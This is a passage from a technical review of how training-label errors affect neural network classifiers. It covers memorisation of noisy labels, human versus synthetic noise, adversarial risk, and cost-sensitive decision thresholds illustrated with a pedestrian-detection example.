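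A safety engineer therefore can't rely on a low overall noise rate. Suppose 2% of a driving dataset shows half-hidden pedestrians, and annotators missed 30% of them. Only 0.6% of all labels are wrong, and the network's overall test error might rise by about as much. But if the network behaves as it did with cats, it will miss about 30% of half-hidden pedestrians.

### Which errors carry over

Nakkiran and Bansal's explanation is that an interpolating network reproduces the label proportions of any group of inputs that it could learn to recognise. They call a grouping $L$ distinguishable if the same kind of network, trained on the same number of samples with the groups as labels, would put a new input in the right group with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Their conjecture is that for every such grouping

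$$(L(x), f(x)) \approx_{\varepsilon} (L(x), y)$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's answer for a new input and $y$ is a label drawn from the same noisy source as the training labels. The symbol means that no combination of groups and answers differs in probability by more than $\varepsilon$ between the two sides.

The conjecture also covers data without added noise. AlexNet, an older image network, classifies only 56.5% of ImageNet test images correctly, but it separates dogs from everything else with 98.4% accuracy. Terriers make up 22.4% of the dogs, and AlexNet classifies 20.9% of the dogs as terriers, although it is often wrong about which ones. The proportions do not match in this way for a group that the network cannot recognise. For example, the cats result failed for a fully connected network that had an error of about 37% on ordinary CIFAR-10 and could not properly tell cats from dogs.

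The formal conjecture is weaker than the experiment suggests, especially for rare groups. The WideResNet has an error of about 4% on the ordinary ten classes, so $\varepsilon$ is about 0.04 for that grouping. A network that classified every cat correctly would differ from the noisy labels by only 0.03, which is less than $\varepsilon$ and so consistent with the conjecture. For the half-hidden pedestrians the difference would be 0.006, so the conjecture predicts missed pedestrians only if the network could learn to pick them out with an error below 0.6%. Nakkiran and Bansal say they don't know exactly which networks and datasets the conjecture applies to.

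They prove the conjecture for one simple method, the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new input the label of the most similar training sample. If the grouping is distinguishable, the nearest training sample to a test cat is almost always another cat, with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. The proof also assumes that the nearest training sample to a random test input is distributed almost like a random input, up to a small error $\delta$. The copied label is then distributed almost like the label of a randomly chosen cat, and 30% of cats are labelled "object". The two sides of the conjecture therefore differ by at most $\varepsilon + \delta$. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, but it suggests that an interpolating network behaves somewhat like a nearest-neighbour classifier, with similarity measured in its learned features.

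### Stopping early and taking votes

The nearest-neighbour picture also suggests voting as a remedy. If a classifier takes a vote among the 15 nearest training samples, and each has a 30% chance of a wrong label, the vote is wrong only about 5% of the time. The theorem does not hold for this classifier because it always gives the most common label among those samples, instead of giving each label in proportion to how often it appears.

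Taking a vote among separately trained networks has a similar effect. Nakkiran and Bansal found that ensembles of interpolating networks came much closer to the best possible classifier than individual networks did. If each network has a 30% chance of classifying a given cat as an object, and their mistakes are independent, a large majority of the networks will usually classify it as an animal.

Stopping early also reduces the errors. Nakkiran and Bansal tracked a WideResNet during training on noisy CIFAR-10 labels. Early on, it reproduced few of the wrong labels and made correspondingly few of those mistakes on test images. Both kinds of error grew as training continued, and the pattern of confusions on the training images stayed almost identical to the pattern on the test images. The cats result also disappeared when they stopped training early.

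Voting, like early stopping, fails if most labels in the group are wrong. If annotators missed 60% of the half-hidden pedestrians, a single interpolating network might still detect about 40% of them, while a large ensemble would miss nearly all.

### Why random errors cancel

In some experiments, wrong labels seem to do networks little harm. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added up to 100 randomly labelled images for each one. With 100 random labels per correct label, a convolutional network classified 91% of MNIST test digits correctly. With 10 random labels per correct label, a deeper network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with five random labels per correct label, the true class was among the network's five highest-ranked classes for 70% of the images.

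The gradient from the previous section explains how this is possible. Let $\alpha$ be the number of random labels per correct one, and let $u$ give each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$. For samples that the network treats alike, the average gradient with respect to the scores is

$$p - \bar{y} = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}(p - y) + \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}(p - u)$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $\bar{y}$ is the average of the recorded ones. The first term is the gradient from clean labels, only weaker. The second pulls all the probabilities towards equality and favours no particular wrong class. At the start of training, when the network gives every class about the same probability, the second term is close to zero. The noise then makes the steps smaller without changing their average direction.

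With ten classes and $\alpha = 100$, the correct class receives 11 of every 101 labels on average and each wrong class receives 10. That small lead is enough to learn from if there are enough samples to average over. A batch of 128 samples contains only one or two labels that are guaranteed to be correct, so random variation in the other labels can easily outweigh them in a single training step. Rolnick and colleagues found that larger batches made training more robust to noise. When they replaced the noisy labels with their exact average, which simulates an infinitely large batch, accuracy did not fall as $\alpha$ rose.

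Consistent errors don't cancel out, because they all favour the same wrong class. In a task with ten classes where 60% of the labels are wrong, the correct class still has 40% of the labels if the errors are spread evenly, and each wrong class has less than 7%. If the errors all give the same wrong class, that class has 60% of the labels and the network learns it instead. More data brings the label proportions closer to these figures, so it helps the network when the errors are spread evenly but reinforces the mistake when they are consistent.

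*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for certain networks, the error approaches the lowest possible value as the dataset grows, as long as the rate of symmetric noise is below $(K-1)/K$ with $K$ classes. With ten classes, this limit is 90%, the point at which the correct label is no more common than any other.

Rolnick and colleagues also tested uneven label errors on MNIST, with 20 noisy labels for every clean one. They made one wrong class increasingly common until it appeared as often as the correct one. Accuracy stayed close to the result for uniform noise until the wrong class was nearly as common as the correct one.

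These results seem to conflict with the cats experiment, where 30% noise in one class was enough to cause errors. The main difference is probably interpolation, meaning whether the network fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. In most of Rolnick and colleagues' experiments, no network could have done this, because they used each image many times with different labels. Repetition alone cannot explain the tolerance, since they got nearly the same accuracy on MNIST when the noisy labels were on separate images. But they selected the learning rate that performed best, whereas Nakkiran and Bansal deliberately trained until the network interpolated.

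Networks also need many correct labels to tolerate noise. On MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were 10 random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct samples did more harm than adding noisy ones. Averaging therefore gives little protection in rare situations, where correct samples are few, even if the errors are perfectly random.

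### Errors made by people

People rarely make random mistakes when they label data. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image. They confused trucks and cars in about 25% to 30% of cases, far more often than they confused other pairs.

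To isolate the effect of human error, Wei and colleagues also created synthetic noise with the same transition matrix. The same share of trucks was labelled "car" in both versions, but in the synthetic version the researchers chose those trucks at random. The table gives the test accuracy of a 34-layer network after standard training. The accuracies for synthetic noise are derived from the differences that Wei and colleagues report.

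| Training labels | Noise rate | Accuracy, human errors | Accuracy, matched synthetic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10, first worker | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10, a wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100, one worker | 40.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

With the original labels, the network reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. At a noise rate of 9%, synthetic errors lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, while human errors lowered it by about five.

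The transition matrix does not show which kinds of image within a class are mislabelled most often. Wei and colleagues divided each class into five clusters of similar images and found that error rates differed between clusters by far more than chance could explain. Suppose 30 of 100 trucks are small pickups and annotators label all 30 as cars. The noise rate is 30% for trucks overall but 100% for pickups, so even a network that perfectly averages the labels of similar images will classify new pickups as cars. If the same 30 errors were spread evenly over all kinds of truck, most trucks of each kind would still be labelled correctly.

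Other studies have mostly found the same. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) found that input-dependent noise was the hardest kind to learn from. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) simulated human error by concentrating wrong labels in clusters of similar inputs, and existing methods for learning with noisy labels performed worse on this kind of noise.

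*NoisywikiHow* (2023) reports the opposite for text. At the same noise rate, a language model generalised much better with real labelling errors than with symmetric noise, and its test accuracy changed less as training went on. The comparison did not match the transition matrix, so it cannot separate the effect of which classes annotators confuse from the effect of which texts they mislabel. On CIFAR-100, the gap in the table is only about one point. Human errors are therefore not always worse for overall accuracy. But even in the text experiment, many remedies that worked on synthetic noise failed on the real errors.

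### What happens to confidence

Wrong labels can make a network's predicted probabilities too low or too high, depending on whether it averages them or memorises them.

Averaging makes the network underconfident. With ten classes and one random label for every correct one, the average loss is smallest when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.55. The network could then classify every image correctly with only 55% confidence. This happens because the second term in the gradient above pushes the probabilities towards equality. It matters for any system that acts only when the probability is above a set threshold.

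When a network memorises a wrong label, its loss on that label keeps falling as the probability it assigns to the label approaches 1. Wei and colleagues counted a training image as memorised once the network gave some class a probability above 0.95. Networks reached this level for wrong labels as well as right ones, and they memorised images more easily with human labels than with matched synthetic ones. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to annotators making their mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images.

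These measurements were taken on training images. Nakkiran and Bansal recorded only which class the network chose, so the cats experiment doesn't show how confident the network was when it classified a new cat as an object. High confidence is plausible, because a new image that shares features with a memorised one will tend to get similar scores, but this is an inference.

Disagreement between models can reveal some of the uncertainty that a single model does not show. Nakkiran and Bansal trained 100 kernel classifiers, an older kind of model, on random sets of 5,000 MNIST digits in which 40% of the zeros were labelled "one". For a typical test image, the share of classifiers choosing each digit was close to that digit's probability under the noisy labels, with an average difference of 0.036. A zero would get about 60% of the votes for "zero" and 40% for "one", and this split would warn an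 engineer of the problem. But if nearly all the labels for a kind of image are wrong in the same way, the models will agree on the wrong answer and their votes will not reveal the error.

### Small changes that flip the answer

A network can classify a test image correctly and still misclassify a nearly identical one. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to cause such a mistake. The adversarial risk at distance $\rho$ is the probability that a random input has a point within that distance where the network's answer differs from the input's true class.

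Interpolating wrong labels creates such points, because the network has to give the wrong answer at every mislabelled sample. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, work out when there are enough of them to endanger a large share of inputs. They assume two classes, independent training samples and a probability $\eta$ that any given label is wrong, whatever the input. Take a bounded region $C$ that contains a share $\mu(C)$ of all inputs, and let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ needed to cover it. If the number of samples $m$ satisfies

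$$m \geq \frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta} \log \frac{2N}{\delta}$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every classifier that interpolates the training set has an adversarial risk of at least $\mu(C)/4$. The result doesn't depend on the type of network or the training method.

The proof starts with the class that makes up at least half of the region. Some of the balls may contain almost no data, but those with a reasonable share together hold at least half of that class. With enough samples, each of these balls very probably contains a mislabelled one. Any two points in a ball of radius $\rho/2$ are at most $\rho$ apart, so every input of that class in the ball is within $\rho$ of a point the network misclassifies. Half of a half gives the factor of one quarter.

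If 100 balls cover all the data, 1% of the labels are wrong and $\delta$ is 5%, the theorem guarantees vulnerability once there are about 664,000 samples. If 10% of the labels are wrong, about 66,000 are enough. Collecting more data at the same noise rate makes the theorem's condition easier to meet, because it adds mislabelled points.

For images, the theorem requires an impossibly large number of samples. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that MNIST, with $\rho = 0.2$, would need more than $10^{784}$. They also show that no general theorem can do much better, because a classifier could be right everywhere except at the exact mislabelled points, and in a high-dimensional space those points can be far from almost all other inputs.

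*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) found that as label noise increased, adversarial error (error on inputs slightly altered to mislead the network) rose sharply, while ordinary test error grew much more slowly. Stopping training early reduced both memorisation and adversarial error. From those results, Paleka and Sanyal put the adversarial error of one CIFAR-10 network at 80% with 10% label noise and a perturbation limit of only 0.004.

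They suggest that the difference comes from the shape of the misclassified region around a mislabelled point. In their example, the data lie on a line and the region is shaped like a T, narrow on the line and wide just above it. Few inputs on the line are misclassified, but a small upward shift moves many of them into the wide part. They found a similar shape in a small network trained on 50 points, of which they had mislabelled about 10%. These examples illustrate the explanation, which they conjecture but do not prove for neural networks.

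Theory for simpler models shows that fitting noise can make a model fragile, but doesn't always. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that it can greatly increase adversarial risk, the expected loss on inputs altered to cause mistakes, even when ordinary test error stays low and the true rule is itself robust. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that with adversarial training, which uses such altered inputs, linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still come close to the lowest possible adversarial risk, as long as the alterations are moderate. The training method can therefore matter a great deal.

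The kind of noise also matters. Paleka and Sanyal trained 34-layer networks until they fit every training label, using either Wei and colleagues' human labels or labels with uniform noise at the same error rates, about 9% for CIFAR-10 and 40% for CIFAR-100. Uniform noise produced higher adversarial risk than human errors on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human labels was almost as robust as the one trained on clean labels.

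This is the reverse of the result for ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, but both can be explained by the way human errors cluster on unusual images. Uniform noise scatters wrong labels throughout the dataset, so many inputs have a wrongly labelled example nearby. Human errors can outnumber the correct labels among unusual images, but they are far from most other inputs. Paleka and Sanyal found that images people had mislabelled had higher memorisation scores than average, a sign that they are atypical.

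They call such noise more benign, which is fair for the average input. But adversarial risk is also an average, so rare cases have little effect on it. If the wrong labels are concentrated in images of half-hidden pedestrians, the network may be fragile or wrong on those images even if it is robust on nearly every image in the test set.

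## What label errors do to decisions when one mistake costs more than another

Most of the results so far give every mistake equal weight. In driving, failing to detect a pedestrian can kill someone, while a false alarm usually causes only a needless stop, so engineers may want a car to brake even when a pedestrian is unlikely. The harm from wrong labels then depends on how probable a pedestrian must be before the car brakes.

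### From costs to a threshold

A cost matrix lists the cost of each decision for each true class. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) defines the best decision for a case as the one with the lowest expected cost, given the case's class probabilities.

Suppose a car can brake or drive on, and correct decisions cost nothing. If $p$ is the probability of a pedestrian ahead, braking costs $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$ on average and driving on costs $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Braking is cheaper when

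$$p > t = \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold $t$ is 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as bad, $t$ is 0.01, and the car should brake for an object that is 98% likely to be a plastic bag. Only the ratio matters, so engineers can set $t$ without putting a price on a life, but they need to decide how many needless stops are as bad as one miss.

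Engineers have to set this threshold deliberately. scikit-learn's guide *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that the software library's default of 0.5 is most likely not optimal. But even a threshold that matches the costs leads to bad decisions if the probabilities are wrong.

### How noise changes the learned probability

Let $\eta$ be the true probability that an image shows a pedestrian. Let $a$ be the rate at which annotators label pedestrians "no pedestrian", and $b$ the rate at which they label other images "pedestrian". An image can get the label "pedestrian" because it shows one and the annotator was right, or because it doesn't and the annotator was wrong. The probability of that label is therefore

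$$\tilde{\eta} = (1-a)\,\eta + b\,(1-\eta) = (1-a-b)\,\eta + b$$

A network that averages the labels of similar images learns $\tilde{\eta}$ instead of $\eta$. If the car brakes when $\tilde{\eta}$ exceeds $t$, it brakes when $\eta$ exceeds $(t-b)/(1-a-b)$. To brake when $\eta$ exceeds $t$, it needs a threshold of $(1-a-b)\,t + b$ on $\tilde{\eta}$.

| Label noise | A threshold of 0.5 acts like | A threshold of 0.01 acts like | Corrected value for 0.01 |
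|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of both classes | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0149 |
| 2% of both classes | 0.5 | less than 0: always brake | 0.0296 |
| 2% of non-pedestrians only | 0.490 | less than 0: always brake | 0.0298 |
| 30% of pedestrians only | 0.714 | 0.0143 | 0.007 |

Symmetric label noise below 50% pulls every probability towards 0.5 but never across it, so decisions at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same. At a threshold of 0.01, a noise rate of 2% makes the car brake for everything, because the network learns a pedestrian probability of 0.02 for an empty road, where the true probability is 0. Among 10,000 images with 100 pedestrians, that means 9,900 false alarms, which at the stated costs is exactly as bad as missing all 100 pedestrians.

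The damage comes from the false "pedestrian" labels, as the third row shows. Pedestrians that annotators miss do much less harm when the threshold is low. If annotators miss 30% of them at random, the network gives an obvious pedestrian a probability of 0.7, which is far above the 0.01 threshold, so the car still brakes. The car wrongly drives on only when the true probability is between 0.01 and 0.0143. At 0.0143, the expected cost is 1.41 false alarms for driving on and 0.99 for braking. The noise therefore adds at most 0.43 of a false alarm to the expected cost of any one decision.

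This result holds only if the network averages the labels and annotators miss all kinds of pedestrian equally often. The interpolating networks in the cats experiment did not average, and copied the wrong labels in proportion. If annotators miss 90% of half-hidden pedestrians, the network gives a half-hidden figure a probability of 0.009 of being a pedestrian when the true probability is 0.09, and the car drives on, with an expected harm equal to about nine false alarms. If they miss all of them, the learned probability is 0 and the car drives on at any positive threshold.

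### Noise tolerance usually assumes equal costs

Researchers often call a method noise-tolerant if training on noisy labels gives the same accuracy on clean data as training on clean labels. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) uses this definition. Accuracy counts misses and false alarms equally, so a method that meets the definition can still fail when the decision threshold is a predicted probability of 0.01.

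They show that a loss tolerates symmetric noise if, for every prediction, the losses under the two possible labels add up to the same constant $K$. With noise rate $\rho$, the expected loss of a prediction $f$ whose correct label is $y$ becomes

$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(f, y) + \rho\,\ell(f, \text{other label}) = (1-2\rho)\,\ell(f, y) + \rho K$$

The noise shrinks the differences between predictions but doesn't change their order. Counting all errors equally meets the condition, since every prediction is wrong under exactly one label.

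Some losses tolerate symmetric label noise because the losses under all possible labels add up to the same total for every prediction. Unequal costs violate this condition. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 99, the total is 1 for predicting "pedestrian" and 99 for predicting "no pedestrian". With 2% noise, predicting "no pedestrian" for an empty road has an expected cost of $0.02 \times 99 = 1.98$ under the noisy labels, while predicting "pedestrian" costs 0.98, so training favours the false alarm.

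Tripathi and Hemachandra (2019), in *Cost Sensitive Learning in the Presence of Symmetric Label Noise*, prove that minimising weighted errors on noisy labels can give a worse classifier than minimising them on clean ones. They set the cost of a false alarm to $\alpha$ and the cost of a miss to $1-\alpha$, so the best classifier predicts positive when the true probability of a positive exceeds $\alpha$. If each label is flipped with probability $\rho$, that threshold becomes $(\alpha-\rho)/(1-2\rho)$. The proof needs only one example where this change raises the cost.

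In their first example, 20% of cases are positive and $\alpha$ is 0.25. The best rule on clean data never raises an alarm, and its average cost is $0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.15$. With 30% noise, the learned probability rises from 0.2 to 0.38, so the rule always raises an alarm and its average cost rises to $0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.20$. These figures are correct if the input feature carries no information about the class, but the printed example gives the two classes separate ranges of the feature, which would allow perfect classification.

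A second example, which doesn't have this problem, has three equally likely points at 3, 8 and 12, and only the last is positive. A cut-off between 8 and 12 classifies all three correctly. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and 42% noise, the best cut-off according to the noisy labels puts all three points in the positive class, at a true cost of 0.2. Restricting the classifier to a single cut-off therefore doesn't prevent the failure.

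The effect also appears in their experiment on Bupa, a set of 345 liver-disorder records with nearly equal classes. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and no adjustment for noise, accuracy on clean test labels was 68% at a noise rate of 20%, 55% at 30% and 51% at 40%. The formula predicts that the classifier will label everything positive once the noise rate exceeds 25%, which would give 51% accuracy because 176 of the 345 records are positive.

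### Why the ranking can survive

As long as $a + b$ is below 1, a higher true probability always gives a higher noisy probability. A network that learns $\tilde{\eta}$ perfectly therefore ranks cases in the same order as one that learns $\eta$, even though its probabilities are wrong. The best classifier for noisy data differs from the best for clean data only in its threshold, and Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2018) base one of their methods in *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* on this fact.

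Pfahler, Bunse and Morik (2021), in *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification*, draw the same conclusion for the ROC curve, which plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged at every threshold. In their application, which is an extreme case, telescopes record gamma rays together with a background of other particles, and nobody can label the real recordings by hand. Pfahler and colleagues labelled an event "gamma" if it came from the region around a known source and "background" if it came from one of five comparison regions. The background arrives from all directions, so about a sixth of it gets the label "gamma". Classifiers trained on these labels performed about as well as those trained on simulated data with true labels.

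Label noise still makes the ranking harder to learn. With 40% symmetric noise, true probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05 become 0.402 and 0.410. The order is unchanged, so a model could learn it from unlimited data, but a finite training set may not reveal a difference that small.

Label noise that depends on the image can also change the ranking. Suppose annotators miss 70% of half-hidden pedestrians but label mannequins and roadside figures correctly. A model that fits these labels gives a half-hidden shape 0.27 when its true probability of being a pedestrian is 0.9, which ranks it below a roadside figure with a true probability of 0.4. No single threshold can then flag the half-hidden shape without also flagging the roadside figure.

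### Correcting the threshold

If an engineer knows $a$ and $b$, correcting the threshold is simple and doesn't require retraining. But at low thresholds it takes a very accurate value of $b$. Suppose the true noise rate is 2% for both classes and the intended threshold is 0.01:

| Assumed noise rate | Threshold used | True probability at which the car brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0198 | always brakes |
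| 1.5% | 0.0247 | 0.005 |
| 2% | 0.0296 | 0.010 |
| 3% | 0.0394 | 0.020 |
| 5% | 0.0590 | 0.041 |

If the estimated rate of false pedestrian labels is one percentage point too low, the original failure remains. If it is one point too high, the threshold doubles, and the car drives on when the probability of a pedestrian is up to twice the intended limit. Errors in estimating $a$, the rate at which annotators miss pedestrians, matter far less. If annotators miss 30% of pedestrians and never label one that isn't there, an engineer who assumes a 20% miss rate gets an effective threshold of 0.0114 instead of 0.01.

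Estimating the rates from the noisy data requires extra assumptions, as Pfahler and colleagues point out. In the formula, an image that certainly shows no pedestrian has a noisy probability of $b$, and one that certainly shows a pedestrian has $1-a$. An engineer could therefore estimate $b$ as the network's lowest output and $1-a$ as its highest, if the data contain such images. An image of an empty road probably qualifies, but a medical dataset may contain no patient who is certain to be healthy. If the lowest true probability is 0.005 instead of 0, the estimate of $b$ is 0.0248 instead of 0.02, and the effective threshold rises to about 0.015 even if the estimate of $a$ is correct.

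Random error can have the opposite effect. If the network's outputs for empty roads vary between 0.01 and 0.03, a threshold based on the lowest, 0.01, will be too low for many of those roads. Pfahler and colleagues add that unequal class sizes make the estimation even harder. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) proves that its method converges to the best classifier for clean data, but leaves to future work how to learn the noisy probability accurately.

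Trying several thresholds on validation data and keeping the one with the lowest cost requires no estimation, but it favours the wrong answer if the validation labels have the same noise. In the 10,000 images with 2% symmetric noise, annotators label 296 "pedestrian", 98 correctly and 198 wrongly. A perfect classifier has a real cost of 0, but it appears to miss the 198 wrongly labelled images and raise two false alarms, which gives an apparent cost of 19,604. A car that always brakes has a real cost of 9,900 but an apparent cost of only 9,704.

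An engineer can set the threshold directly using a small set of correctly labelled cases, an option that Pfahler and colleagues also mention. At a threshold of 0.01, however, this set may need to include thousands of images. If 2,500 similar images each had a 0.01 probability of showing a pedestrian, 25 of them, give or take 5, would show one, so even this many images would let the engineer estimate the probability only to within about a fifth of its value.

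Checking the images labelled "pedestrian" may take less work. The example has only 296 of them, and two thirds of the labels are wrong. Correcting all the wrong labels reduces $b$ to zero. The 2% of pedestrians that annotators missed remain mislabelled, but a threshold of 0.01 then acts like one of 0.0102.

In one special case, the noise rates aren't needed at all. Let $\pi$ be the true share of pedestrians and $\tilde{\pi}$ the share of images labelled "pedestrian". The two shares obey the same formula as the probabilities, so

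$$\tilde{\eta} - \tilde{\pi} = (1-a-b)(\eta - \pi)$$

A threshold of $\tilde{\pi}$ on the noisy probability is therefore the same as a threshold of $\pi$ on the true one. This threshold maximises the average of the two classes' detection rates, one of the measures that Natarajan and colleagues study. It also suits the driving example, where both $\pi$ and the intended threshold are 0.01, and $\tilde{\pi}$ is 0.0296. But if a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the intended threshold is 0.001, and $\tilde{\pi}$ is no longer the right threshold for the noisy probability. $\tilde{\pi}$ must also come from data with the same share of pedestrians as the road, not from a set to which engineers have added pedestrians.

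### Weighting the loss

Engineers can instead build the costs into training with a class weight. If samples labelled "pedestrian" have a weight of $v$ and all others a weight of 1, the average loss is smallest at a probability of

$$q = \frac{v\,\tilde{\eta}}{v\,\tilde{\eta} + 1 - \tilde{\eta}}$$

This exceeds 0.5 exactly when $\tilde{\eta}$ exceeds $1/(1+v)$. A weight of 99 with a threshold of 0.5 therefore gives the same decisions as no weight with a threshold of 0.01, and it fails in the same way. With 2% symmetric noise, the weighted network gives an empty road a 67% probability of containing a pedestrian.

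Natarajan and colleagues prove that a suitably weighted loss leads to the best classifier for clean data, given enough samples and a large enough family of classifiers. The weights have to reflect the noise rates as well as the costs. Here the costs alone would give a weight of 99. With 2% symmetric noise, the right weight is about 33. If annotators miss 30% of pedestrians but never label anything else as a pedestrian, it is about 142. An engineer who knows the costs but not the noise rates therefore cannot tell whether 99 is too high or too low.

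The proofs assume known noise rates that depend only on the class. In their experiments, Natarajan and colleagues chose the weight by cross-validation, that is, by training on one part of the data and testing on the rest. *Learning with Noisy Labels*, an earlier paper by the same team, reports over 88% accuracy on a synthetic dataset with 40% of labels corrupted. That is good evidence for the method under equal costs, but accuracy doesn't measure whether the method places a threshold of 0.01 correctly.

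Unlike moving the threshold, weighting changes what the network learns, which is a further disadvantage. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* reports that standard training with losses designed around safety suffered from overfitting and instability. If engineers later revise the costs or the noise estimate, they have to retrain the network, whereas they can change a threshold in seconds.

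### Doing without the noise rate

Tripathi and Hemachandra propose two methods for symmetric noise that don't require the noise rate $\rho$. One trains a linear classifier with a cost-weighted squared loss. They argue that noise multiplies all the classifier's scores by $1-2\rho$, which leaves every decision the same. However, their proof still weights each sample by its true class after its label has flipped, when only the recorded label is available in training. Their first example contradicts the theorem. With an uninformative feature, the classifier's score has the same sign as the learned probability minus the threshold $\alpha$. This difference is negative on clean data ($0.2 - 0.25$) and positive on noisy data ($0.38 - 0.25$), so the decision changes.

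The other method discards some samples with negative labels so that the classifier can use a threshold of 0.5, which symmetric noise doesn't affect. A theorem by Elkan gives the fraction of negatives to keep, which is one in 99 for a threshold of 0.01. But the engineer has to select by recorded label. Of the 10,000 images, about 98 labelled "no pedestrian" would remain, alongside all 296 labelled "pedestrian". Nearly all of the 98 are labelled correctly, but 198 of the 296 show no pedestrian. Two thirds of the images without a pedestrian in the new set are therefore mislabelled, up from 2% before the selection, and the classifier learns to brake for them.

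Tripathi and Hemachandra acknowledge that this method has no guarantee, and justify it by its results. On four small datasets, mostly medical, both methods were about as accurate as those of Natarajan and colleagues, which use the true noise rate. On Bupa, tuning an additional parameter raised the second method's accuracy from 55% to 88% at a noise rate of 30%.

The tuning in effect raised the threshold from 0.25 to 0.4, which is the corrected value for 30% noise. This looks like luck, because the tuning gave the same value at 10% and 20% noise, where the corrected thresholds are 0.3 and 0.35. At 40% noise, it left the threshold at 0.25 or lowered it, although the corrected value is 0.45, and accuracy fell to 61%. Tripathi and Hemachandra ask whether guarantees must be given up when the noise rate is unknown. For unequal costs, the formula suggests that they must, unless something else is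 known about the data, because the same noisy probability of 0.02 can come from an empty road with 2% noise or a real 2% risk with no noise.

### More than two classes

With several classes, some confusions are worse than others. *Mitigating Risk in Neural Network Classifiers*, by Alpizar Santana, Calinescu and Paterson, gives the example of a car that mistakes a bicycle for a motorbike and misjudges its speed when overtaking. Correcting probabilities for label noise also requires the whole transition matrix, which records how often each class is mislabelled as each other class. For ten classes, that means 90 error rates.

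Alpizar Santana and colleagues rate the risk of each confusion between classes on a five-point scale, based on how often the system will meet the true class, how serious the confusion is, and how often trained networks make it on test data. They then train more networks with a loss weight of 2, 5 or 10 for the confusions whose risk is too high, and use a search algorithm to combine networks into an ensemble. None of these steps corrects for noise.

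On CIFAR-10, nine confusions exceeded their limit. Weighted training alone didn't reduce the average remaining risk, which was 5.45 compared with 5.17 for ordinary networks. This may be partly because each weighted network targeted only one confusion, while the average covers all nine. The printed formula also weights a sample by its class alone, so it penalises mistaking a bicycle for a motorbike no more than mistaking it for a bird. Ensembles of ten networks reduced the remaining risk to 0.23 and also improved overall classification. The paper presents this as work in progress and doesn't compare these ensembles with equally large ensembles of ordinary networks, so it's unclear how much the risk weighting contributed.

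Ratings on a five-point scale are useful where engineers can rank harms but can't measure them exactly. The ratings still depend on correct test labels. If annotators label most half-hidden cyclists as background and the network learns to do the same, the test will show few confusions between cyclists and background. The method would then rate one of the most dangerous errors as low-risk and leave its weight unchanged.

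## Methods that give suspect samples less weight

Engineers can rarely check every label, so researchers have developed training methods that limit the harm from wrong labels. Most of these methods treat a large loss as a sign that a sample's label may be wrong. Some then reduce the sample's effect on the network's weights, while others leave the sample out or replace its label.

### Robust losses

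With cross-entropy, a sample whose labelled class gets probability $p$ pulls on the score of that class with strength $1-p$, so the worst-fitting samples pull hardest. Absolute error, which for a classifier is simply $1-p$, has a pull of $p(1-p)$. Generalised cross-entropy lies between the two:

$$\ell_q = \frac{1-p^q}{q}, \qquad \text{pull} = p^q(1-p)$$

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ChronoSelect*, explain that it approaches cross-entropy as $q$ approaches 0 and equals absolute error when $q$ is 1. They set $q$ to 0.7, which gives these values:

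| Probability of the labelled class | Cross-entropy | Generalised, $q = 0.7$ | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.093 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

In the earlier example, the 990 correctly labelled samples with a probability of 0.99 together pulled as hard under cross-entropy as the 10 mislabelled ones with a probability of 0.01. Under generalised cross-entropy, the correctly labelled group pulls 25 times as hard as the mislabelled group, and under absolute error, 99 times as hard.

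*Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* connects these losses to Huber's M-estimation by writing each as a function of cross-entropy. It follows that generalised cross-entropy multiplies a sample's cross-entropy gradient by $p^q$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the sample's label. Labels to which the network assigns low probability therefore have less influence on training.

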